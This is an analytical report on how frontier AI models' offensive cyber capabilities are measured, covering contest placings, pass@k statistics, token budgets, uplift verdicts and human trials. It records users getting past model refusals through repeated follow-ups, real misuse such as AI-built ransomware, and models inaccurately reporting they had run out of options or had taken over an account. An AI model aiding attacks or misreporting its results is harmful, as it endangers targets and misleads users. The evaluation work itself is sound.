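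A contest placing depends on who enters. At picoCTF, 3,927 of the 10,460 teams solved no challenges. Excluding them moves Claude from the top 3% to the top 5%. The difference is small here but could be large in a contest with many casual entrants. Claude might also have placed much lower with the same capability if more professionals had entered.

Placings also depend on speed. At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Judged on the first hour alone, it would have looked like an elite competitor. At HackTheBox, the Anthropic researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that with the same ability and an on-time start, Claude would have placed 22nd instead of 30th, and first among the AI teams.

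The conditions were not quite equal. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once on different tasks, which a single human competitor can't do. In the first defensive contest, attackers were less aggressive towards Claude than towards the human teams, and in the regional final Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras. But Claude also lost time to problems a person would not have had. One server showed a text animation of an aquarium to anyone who logged in. The animation filled Claude's context window, and by the time Claude had summarised it, it had lost track of its task.

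#### Placing a model after the contest

Researchers can also run a model on tasks from a past contest and compare its score with the final scoreboard. This is easier than entering a live contest but less reliable. Shao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 26 tasks from CSAW's 2023 qualifying round. It solved 12 and scored 1,319 points, which would have placed it 135th of 1,176 teams, ahead of about 88%.

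*NYU CTF Bench* reports only 300 points for GPT-4 in the same round, with the same number of teams and the same median score. That is just above the median of 225 and well below the mean of 587. The higher score came from ten runs of each task and the lower one from five, which may explain part of the difference. A claim that GPT-4 was "better than most human teams" could therefore mean that it was near the top tenth or just above the median.

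Results also varied between years. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Claude 3 scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the human median of 1,321, but no points in either 2023 round. A few tasks worth many points can decide a placing, especially for a model that solves very few. Anyone using placings to track progress would need results from several contests.

### CAISI's results without expertise tiers

CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, for example, does not use expertise tiers. NIST's account gives results on developing attacks and on a simulated network, along with an overall score that compares the model with others.

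For attack development, the institutes used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The test records which milestones a model reaches on each, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open model. Kimi K3's score reflects only partial progress, because it did not reach the final milestone on any of the weaknesses. The leading US models reached it on 20 on average.

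In the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment's only human measure is an estimate that the range would take an expert about 20 hours.

#### The overall score

The overall score draws on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to put people and questions on a common scale. A simple version gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty d, and estimates both from which models solve which tasks. NIST explains that 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A standard formula with that property is

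probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − θ) / 400)).

A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, but its practical effect depends on the task's difficulty. It would raise a 50% chance to about 91%, and a 1% chance on a much harder task to about 9%.

This method doesn't require anyone to decide what a student or a professional could do. A task counts as difficult because capable models fail it, so the order of difficulty can change as new results arrive. The score can combine several tests and has a margin of error. It still separates models that have passed the highest human tier, as long as testers keep adding harder tasks.

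The result depends on which tests were used. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, because of the way the model was hosted, while the other models' scores used more tasks from more areas of hacking. NIST therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that doesn't correct for the narrowness of the test. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers compared with its other skills, its overall score is misleading.

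#### What readers lose without tiers

The score is meaningful only in comparison with other models. A gain of 400 points shows that a model has improved a great deal, but not whether it now outperforms a student or an experienced professional. The label "apprentice" at least gives a rough idea of that, even if the evidence for it is thin.

NIST partly makes up for this by describing what the model can attack. It concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. It also says the range was easier than a real network because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way through that the designers had deliberately left. A company could compare its own network with that description, which it could not do with a label such as "practitioner-level".

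## From task scores to a statement about the model

AISI wrote that models "started completing expert-level tasks" in 2025, and a single success was enough to make that true. To say that a model *is* at expert level, a tester would need to show that it solves most expert tasks, and probably that it does so reliably.

Whether a model qualifies as "expert level" depends on the success rate the tester requires, the number of attempts and tokens the tester allows, and the number of tasks in the tier. Changing any of these can move the same model above or below that level.

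### Choosing the bar

The table applies four possible definitions of "expert level" to UK AISI's expert-tier scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI published in April 2026:

| Requirement | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One success on one expert task | Met | Met |
| Half the tasks solved at least once in five attempts | Met (71.4%) | Met (90.5%) |
| Success in half of single attempts | Barely met (52.4%) | Met (66.7%) |
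| Success in 80% of single attempts | Not met | Not met |

UK AISI doesn't appear to have published a rule for when a model is "at" a tier. It has used success rates of both 50% and 80% to estimate how long a task models can handle.

The choice of bar can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 on expert tasks of any model UK AISI had tested, but only the second-highest pass@1. Claude Mythos Preview, with 73%, presumably had the highest pass@1.

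*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures "reach" and "reliability" separately instead of using a single threshold. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, so one lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, newer models improved on both measures, and most on the harder tasks.

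OpenAI's figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. If both scores came from the same five attempts, dividing pass@1 by pass@5 gives the average success rate on the tasks that a model solved at least once. The result is about 74% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's higher pass@1 therefore came with more solved tasks, at about the same average reliability. It may still be more reliable on the tasks GPT-5.4 could already do, since the newly solved tasks were probably harder and would have lowered its average.

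### Repeated attempts

This table shows how a model's chance of passing a task changes with the rule, assuming that the attempts are independent:

| Success rate per attempt | At least once in 5 | At least once in 10 | At least twice in 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 8% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 47% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 81% | 3% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 59% |

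A task in the top row would usually count as solved under pass@10, but rarely under the two-in-five rule that McFadyen and colleagues use. Even a model that succeeds nine times in ten would often fail a test that requires five successes in a row.

These calculations work for a single task, not for an average over many tasks. If GPT-5.5 had a 66.7% chance on every expert task, its pass@5 would be 99.6%, but it was 90.5%. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 98%, but the actual score was 71.4%. Both models solved some tasks often and others never, and extra attempts help little on a task the model can't solve. A reader therefore can't convert one tester's pass@1 into another's pass@5 without the results for each task.

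The gap between the two measures is especially large for long attacks. OpenAI's card also reports Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. GPT-5.5 solved only two more of the 11 scenarios at least once than GPT-5.4 did (seven, compared with five), but the average success rate nearly tripled, from 9% to 26%. On Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-5.5 solved every challenge at least once, but it succeeded in only 54% of its attempts at those about evading detection.

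OpenAI's own cyber range tests were easier still to pass, because a model had 16 trials at each scenario and needed only one success. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. Under this rule, a model that completes a scenario only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing it, so luck can decide borderline cases. GPT-5.4 failed a firewall evasion scenario that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at that attack, or it may have been unlucky in its 16 trials.

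Testers also have to decide when an attempt ends. In the tests of o1, US AISI and UK AISI usually stopped the run when the model submitted an answer, but on tasks where a user could easily tell whether an answer had worked, they let the model continue until it was right or ran out of time. In the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the software reported whether the model had completed the task. This feedback is reasonable for hacking, since attackers can usually see whether they have got in. But pass@1 then measures success in one long session, which may include several wrong answers.

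### The number of tasks in a tier

OpenAI gives a margin of error for each of UK AISI's scores but not the number of expert tasks. The percentages fit a tier of 21 tasks, and the margins provide a further check. When a model either solves or fails each of n tasks, and solves a share p of them, a common formula for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1)).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of tasks. The joint report on o1 also divides by n − 1.

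With 21 tasks, 19 successes give GPT-5.5 a score of 90.5% ± 12.9, and 15 give GPT-5.4 a score of 71.4% ± 19.8. These figures match OpenAI's card to the last decimal place. A tier of 42 tasks could give the same percentages, but the margin for GPT-5.5 would be only 9 points.

The tier therefore very probably had 21 tasks, although neither organisation has published the number. The single-attempt scores are also consistent with 21 tasks. Five attempts at each would make 105 attempts, of which 70 successes would be 66.7% and 55 would be 52.4%. UK AISI's full suite could also contain 21 expert tasks. The 70 tasks that AISI used in July included eight expert ones, so 13 of the other 26 tasks in the suite would have to be expert tasks.

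On this reading, GPT-5.5's lead of 19 percentage points in pass@5 comes from four tasks. Suppose it solved those four and everything GPT-5.4 solved. If the models were equally capable, each of the four tasks would have been equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. That is too often to rule out chance by the usual standard of one in 20. Other results in the card also favour GPT-5.5, so it probably was the stronger model, but the pass@5 scores on this tier aren't enough to establish that.

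The margins also affect whether a model meets a bar. GPT-5.4's pass@1 of 52.4% has a margin of 19.2 points, so its true success rate on tasks like these could plausibly be from 33% to 72%. For GPT-5.5, with a margin of 15.9 points, the range is 51% to 83%. We can therefore say with some confidence that GPT-5.5 meets the "half of single attempts" bar, but GPT-5.4 may not.

GPT-5.5's pass@5 score is 90.5% on 21 tasks, and adding the margin gives an impossible upper limit of 103.4%. The formula assumes that the error is the same size in both directions, which works badly for small tiers and scores near 100%. The Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, gives a range of about 71% to 97%. GPT-5.5 might therefore solve fewer than three quarters of a larger set of similar tasks.

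This table shows how much one task and the margin of error matter in tiers of different sizes, for a model that solves about half the tasks:

| Tier | Tasks | Value of one task | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI expert, 70-task subset | 8 | 12.5 points | ± 37 points |
| UK AISI apprentice, December 2024 | 13 | 7.7 points | ± 28 points |
| UK AISI expert, April 2026 (inferred) | 21 | 4.8 points | ± 22 points |
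| OpenAI "professional level", July 2026 | 63 | 1.6 points | ± 12 points |

In the tier with eight tasks, a model that solves five scores 62.5%, and one that solves six scores 75%. No score in between is possible when each task counts as either solved or failed. Averaging the success rate over several attempts allows finer differences, but the result still depends on only eight tasks.

Testers also use error bars of different widths. The o1 report shows one standard error on each side of the score. CAISI used 95% intervals for Kimi K3, which are about twice as wide for the same data. A reader comparing the two charts by eye could conclude the o1 results were much more precise than they were. Neither kind of error bar covers mistakes in rating the tasks, and US AISI and UK AISI warn that theirs also leave out the effect of a different scaffold.

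### Two apprentice scores for o1

The o1 report gives the pass@10 score for the 13 apprentice tasks as 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. Only 46% is possible if every task counted equally.

In the detailed results, o1's overall scores of 79% on non-expert tasks and 36% on apprentice tasks match its scores for vulnerability discovery, so somebody may have copied both from there. Four successes on 11 tasks would give 36%, which would fit if 11 apprentice tasks tested vulnerability discovery.

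Alternatively, the summary could have repeated the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for o1 by mistake, since Claude scored 46% on apprentice tasks in both places. UK AISI might also have weighted some tasks more than others. The report mentions a "scoring mechanism" that reduces bias when one task tests several skills, but the section it refers to doesn't describe one. Weighting could also explain why o1 has a pass@10 of 60% on three apprentice-level operating-system tasks, which would be impossible if the tasks counted equally. For the apprentice tier as a whole, 46% is still the likelier score, because it doesn't require assuming an undisclosed weighting.

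o1 tied with Claude if it scored 46% and was ten points behind if it scored 36%. But the standard error for six successes on 13 tasks is 14 points, so neither score shows which model was better at apprentice tasks. If UK AISI had written "6 of 13" beside the percentage, readers could have seen which number was wrong.

### Token budgets

A tier score also depends on how many tokens the model may use. In their study of token budgets, AISI and Irregular wrote that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. They warned that such an increase could take a model past a capability threshold that would have seemed far away in a test with a smaller budget.

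The effect is probably largest in the upper tiers. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of its 2026 work, reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute need thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks need millions, and week-long tasks need billions. A token limit therefore stops models on the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested completed the 20-hour cyber range "The Last Ones" with a token limit below 30 million. If expert tasks are generally longer than apprentice tasks, a low limit makes the gap between the two tiers look wider than it is.

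AISI also estimated how the token limit affects a model's "80% time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to four hours at 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the others. In May, AISI said that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours. It also said that without the 2.5-million limit, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Unless it has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation from shorter ones.

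The token limit also changes the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few to find a model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks and found that all ten were still improving at that point. But their definition of "still improving" is easy to meet. With five attempts per task, a model would qualify if two of its 355 attempts succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens. AISI provides better evidence, having found that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports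 no plateau on two cyber ranges, where performance rose steadily each time the budget grew by the same factor.

A tester could instead use the same tokens for more attempts. Ten attempts at 2.5 million tokens use up to 25 million per task, while five at 50 million use up to 250 million. But many short attempts are a poor substitute for a long one if each stops before the model can finish. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps changes from one command to the next, such as a computer system. CTF tasks usually have such an environment.

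Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It therefore accounts for both the budget and the number of attempts. If each attempt costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $100. The figure is high when the token limit is very low, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Cost per success is more useful than a tier score for judging whether an attack is affordable, but it depends on the developer's current prices.

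The right limit depends on what the tester wants to claim. A tester comparing models from different years needs to give them all the same budget, even a small one. To say what a model can do, the tester has to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, or report the score as a minimum. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest that gives a meaningful result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly plots performance against the amount of thinking the model does.

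### When a model solves nearly all of the top tier

A saturated tier can no longer rank models, and its scores can look more certain than they are. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on UK AISI's lower tiers, and the usual formula gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero. But a model that would fail 13% of similar tasks has about a 5% chance of solving every task in a 21-task tier. In an eight-task tier, a model that would fail 31% has about the same chance.

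AISI kept its 2.5-million-token limit partly so that it could keep measuring and comparing models for longer. It acknowledged that the limit, together with a simple scaffold, artificially lowers success rates. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could not put a useful upper bound on their time horizons. The lower scores help track progress but would understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

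Models that solve the same tasks can still differ in cost. AISI compared costs on tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Both models would get the same tier score on these tasks, but an attacker with a fixed budget could make more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

Testers need harder tasks when models already do well on the existing ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports only small differences between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of individual skills, because both models already did well on many of them. The gap was larger on the long scenarios of CyScenarioBench, where Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. That test may not remain useful for long either, because Astra solved nine of its ten scenarios at least once.

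If UK AISI adds harder tasks to its expert tier, a model's score could fall even though the model hasn't changed. If it doesn't, every sufficiently capable model will score close to 100%, even if some are much better than others.

*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Irregular's newest tests, FrontierCyber, in which models attack real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses and no prepared route to success. It is much harder for a model to solve all of these tasks, but they are also hard to assign to a tier in advance, because Irregular's grading method starts from a known solution and there may not be one until a model finds it.

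## From the difficulty of tasks to claims about attackers

Task scores measure what a model does in a test with no human user. Developers and governments mostly want to know how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. They worry in particular that a novice with the model could do what an expert does.

That claim doesn't follow from the scores alone, even for a model that solves expert tasks nearly every time. It also requires these premises:

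- The tasks resemble the work that experts do in real attacks.
- The novice can direct the model and recognise whether it has succeeded.
- The model's safeguards don't stop it from helping, or the novice can get around them.
- The model or the novice can handle the parts of an attack that the tasks leave out.

The premises can hold for one model but not for another. For example, safeguards may stop a novice who uses a closed model through its developer's service, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

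### Irregular's verdicts on operators

Irregular often uses its test results to make claims about attackers, stating which kind of "operator" (the person running an attack) a model would help.

Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* described GPT-5 as smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable tool for attackers. Later in 2025, Irregular made a judgment about attackers of a particular skill level. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled operator, because the model could not solve most hard tasks. A moderately skilled person can presumably do the easier tasks unaided, so a model gives that person new abilities only if it solves harder ones. By the same logic, Sonnet 4.5 might have helped a novice more, since a novice can do less alone, but Irregular gave no verdict on novices.

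Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model could help moderately skilled operators, and highly skilled ones on narrow subtasks. Irregular reached similar verdicts in its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex and in *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In April 2026, its verdict on GPT-5.5 added novices to the operators the model could help. The table lists these verdicts with two of the results behind them: the number of long attack scenarios each model solved at least once, and its success rate at avoiding detection.

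| Model | Operators who benefit, according to Irregular | Scenarios solved | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Moderately skilled, to a limited extent | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Moderately skilled, and highly skilled on narrow subtasks | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Particularly moderately skilled, and highly skilled on narrow subtasks | None | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mostly moderately skilled, and highly skilled on narrow subtasks | 5 of 11 | Not given |
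| GPT-5.5 | Novice and moderately skilled, and highly skilled on narrow subtasks | 7 of 11 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None named | 7 of 11 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | None named | 9 of 10 | 52% |

GPT-5.5's better results on the long scenarios could justify adding novices to the label. A user needs less skill when the model can finish a whole scenario than when it can only do separate pieces of an attack, which the user must then join up. But Irregular doesn't appear to have published a rule for how much a model must solve before it counts as helping a novice, and no novices took part in the tests.

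The wording also changed when the results hardly did. Irregular considered GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex materially similar, and the newer model scored lower on finding and exploiting weaknesses (72%, compared with 80%). But Irregular wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex "can provide assistance" to moderately skilled operators and that GPT-5.3-Codex offers them "a notable performance boost", so someone who read only these verdicts might have thought the newer model was more capable.

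The verdict on GPT-5.5 appears in two versions. OpenAI's system card says the model provides "significant uplift" to a novice or moderately skilled operator in tasks such as vulnerability research, and can assist even highly skilled ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* makes a weaker claim, that the improvement is "most relevant" for novice and moderately skilled operators, which identifies who gains most but not how much. Both versions mention weak operational security, but only Irregular's adds that the results measure "assisted reasoning" and not how well the model would do in real attacks.

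Even "assisted reasoning" overstates what tests show when the model works alone. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it let the model work autonomously for up to 1,000 tool calls per run. To measure assistance, Irregular would have needed to compare people working with and without the model.

### What "novice" and "moderately skilled" mean

Irregular doesn't define the operator tiers it uses in these verdicts, and the tiers don't match its earlier scale. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) sorts attackers into non-technical people, technical non-experts, niche experts, cybersecurity experts and nation states, and adds a category for an AI model acting alone. On that scale, "novice" could mean either of the lowest two tiers, and "moderately skilled" could mean a niche expert or someone between a non-expert and an expert.

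AI developers use similar words in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, has compared the frameworks' definitions. Amazon's is unusually concrete because it gives the example of a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. The forum also found that when frameworks use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" uplift, developers have to judge how much help is too much. Both "significant" and "novice" are therefore undefined in the phrase "significant uplift to a novice".

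A novice in one study can also be quite different from a novice in another. UK AISI's example of a technical non-expert is a data analyst. In a 2024 study at Meta, participants counted as novices if they lacked professional offensive experience, relevant competition experience or a hacking certificate, whatever their job, so some may have been skilled software engineers.

#### Skill, money and organisation

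Scales that extend up to governments measure more than skill. UK AISI's levels 5 and 6 differ only in whether a nation state is moderately or well resourced. RAND, an American research organisation, makes the role of resources explicit in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, about protecting the files that contain a trained model. It describes five categories of "operational capacity":

1. amateur attempts
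2. professional opportunistic efforts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insider threats
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. top-priority operations by the most capable institutions

RAND describes each category by the people, time and money behind an operation, along with existing infrastructure and access. The second category is roughly one capable professional working for several weeks with up to $10,000. The third is roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and the fifth can involve 1,000 people and $1 billion.

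Scales that measure different things can rank the same two attackers in opposite orders. Irregular ranks attackers by what they know, and gives a cybercrime organisation as its example of a niche expert, one level below a cybersecurity expert. RAND ranks attackers by what they can carry out, and puts cybercrime syndicates above a lone professional because a syndicate has more people and money.

A model that solves expert tasks may give an attacker the knowledge, and many copies of it may do some of the work, but they don't provide an employee inside the target company or a government's existing access to telephone networks. A novice with such a model therefore doesn't automatically move up RAND's scale.

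Irregular's 2024 scale separates two kinds of help for attackers. An "expertise upgrade" lets them do something new, such as a technical non-expert running an attack from start to finish. A "scale upgrade" lets them do more of what they can already do, such as a criminal group sending tailored deceptive emails to many more victims. Task tiers are mainly useful for judging expertise upgrades and are a poor guide to scale upgrades, which depend more on cost and speed.

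### What cyber ranges add

Irregular has said that competition tasks are often unrealistic. Cyber ranges are closer to real attacks because the model must choose a route and link many steps, which a novice using the model would otherwise have to do.

But the easier ranges leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. On AISI's ranges, Claude Mythos Preview and later Kimi K3 faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. They could try one noisy approach after another, whereas in a guarded network the first alert might have led someone to disconnect the machine the model was using.

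AISI's conclusion therefore covered only small, weakly defended networks that the attacker could already access. A novice would still have to choose a suitable target and gain initial access, which the range provided.

OpenAI's own ranges included one scenario that temporarily locked the model out if it tripped too many defences at once. The model had to work out the network's detection rules and avoid triggering them. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed all 16 trials, while GPT-5.5 passed at least one. This is real progress, but an attacker with a single target may not get 16 tries.

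#### Staying hidden

Irregular's remaining concern about GPT-5.5 was operational security. In Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, this includes avoiding detection, adapting to what a particular target monitors, leaving little evidence for investigators and hiding who was responsible.

The evasion scores in the table cover only part of this, and they have stayed at about 50% while the other scores rose. In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at its network and exploitation tasks but in only 52% of attempts at evasion. If an attack required the model to avoid detection three times, with a 52% chance of success each time, the model would remain undetected in about 14% of attacks, however good it was at everything else.

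How much this matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who will accept any victim could try ten similar companies and have about a 78% chance of completing at least one attack unnoticed. It matters much more to someone who needs to enter one particular company or stay there for months.

Irregular's tests and analysis leave out some parts of an attack, such as recruiting people to help and buying useful goods on criminal markets. A novice might fail at these even with a model that never fails at hacking, but could also pay someone else to do them.

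#### Tests on real systems

Success in newer tests is harder to dismiss as a product of artificial tasks. Besides beating AISI's hardest range, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown weaknesses in a widely used database system and a modern phone.

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it had not seen the model succeed against fully hardened targets. This verdict is about targets and doesn't name any kind of operator. It is easier to support than the GPT-5.5 verdict because Irregular tested Astra on real systems but did not test people using it.

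### Trials with people

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) includes one of the earlier studies of cyber uplift. The participants were 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 technical people without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, Meta's model at the time. Meta found no significant improvement in how much of the challenge participants completed when they had the model.

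The design makes it hard to isolate any effect of the model, because everyone used the model second, when they might have been more practised or more tired, and the two challenges might not have been equally hard. Randomly assigning people to work with or without a model, and giving both groups the same challenges, avoids both problems.

#### RAND's randomised trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial RAND ran for UK AISI, in which 157 participants attempted three complete attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers separated novices from more technical participants.

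On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. But most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on novices. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 40. With a completion rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 22 points. The true effect on the easiest chain could then have been anything from a slight loss to a gain of 40 points.

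The results for the harder attack chains are stronger evidence against the inference, because they show that a model's best result on an isolated task was a poor guide to what its users could do. In 2025, UK AISI recorded the first success by a model on an expert-level task, but people using that year's leading models could hardly ever complete these chains.

Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but this was not statistically significant either.

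Safeguards hindered participants but did not fully block them. Half of the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those, about a fifth of everyone with access, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas testers often measure capability with the safeguards removed. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and warned that its results did not directly describe the risk from the version with safeguards.

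#### Contests and learning

NeuroGrid, a contest that Hack The Box organised in November 2025, offers a larger but less reliable comparison. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but teams entered as one or the other, so the two groups may have differed in skill or commitment before they started.

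News reports differed on which teams AI helped most. Help Net Security wrote that the AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Neither report is good evidence about novices, and rank is a poor substitute for prior skill here because a team's rank depends on how much the AI helped it.

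Studies of learning examine whether people keep the skill without the AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* warns that students may finish tasks faster with AI without learning to do them alone. This is a reasonable concern for teachers, but it may not matter to an attacker who can keep using the model.

### Recorded misuse by low-skilled attackers

Real attacks provide evidence that trials cannot, because attackers must deal with safeguards, choose targets and handle whatever goes wrong. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and had sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built or repaired core parts of the software without AI.

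This case supports the idea that a person with little skill can direct a model well enough to make a working tool. It also shows how one person's uplift can spread, because the buyers didn't need to use a model themselves. But Anthropic had no direct comparison, so it inferred what the seller could have done without a model.

In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical ability had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords, and tended to move on when a target was better protected. This looks much more like an increase in scale than in expertise, because AI helped an unskilled attacker carry out hundreds of break-ins, any one of which a skilled attacker could have done.

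Such cases show that misuse is possible, but not how common it is. Companies can report only the misuse they notice, and they are less likely to hear about novices who gave up or attackers who hid their use of AI well.

### When the model needs little direction

In RAND's trial, people had to question a chatbot and then carry out its advice. An agent can do much of that work itself. If it can finish an attack from a simple instruction, the user's lack of skill matters much less.

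RAND researchers made this case themselves a month after publishing the trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when processes stopped responding.

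This is strong evidence that the trial's results were out of date within months. It doesn't show whether better models or the move from chatbots to agents made the difference, because both changed. The new work also didn't test novices. The researchers had set up the targets and knew that the challenges had solutions. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues nonetheless expect unskilled people to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. They want future tests to include active defenders.

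Money can also replace some of the user's skill. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. By September 2026, the argument applied to much harder targets. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" if it has the right tools and access.

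#### What a person still contributed

A study from November 2026 suggests that direction still mattered for at least one cheaper model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a company's systems to find weaknesses. They formed 20 pairs, matched mainly by experience, and chose one person in each pair at random to use Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same simulated network.

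People with the model found 15.3 valid security problems on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. The groups differed more in how far they got, with 13 of the 20 people with the model reaching the internal network and finding a problem there, compared with three of the 20 without it. However, the person with the highest score worked without AI.

The researchers also ran the agent by itself. It found 22 problems, more than the average person in either group, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one application that did not lead there. A participant whose model was stuck on the same application reached the network by telling the model to try another.

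Another participant kept going after the model reported that it had run out of options, and eventually reached the internal network. A third accepted a similar report and stopped. The model's ability was the same in both cases, but only one user had the judgement or stubbornness to doubt its report. Competition tasks rarely test whether a user would do so, because the solver knows that a solution exists and the flag confirms success.

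Users also had to recognise false successes. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings that people with the model submitted. In one report, the model had described a suspected weakness as an account takeover although nobody had taken over an account. A novice might believe such a report and plan the next step around access they didn't have.

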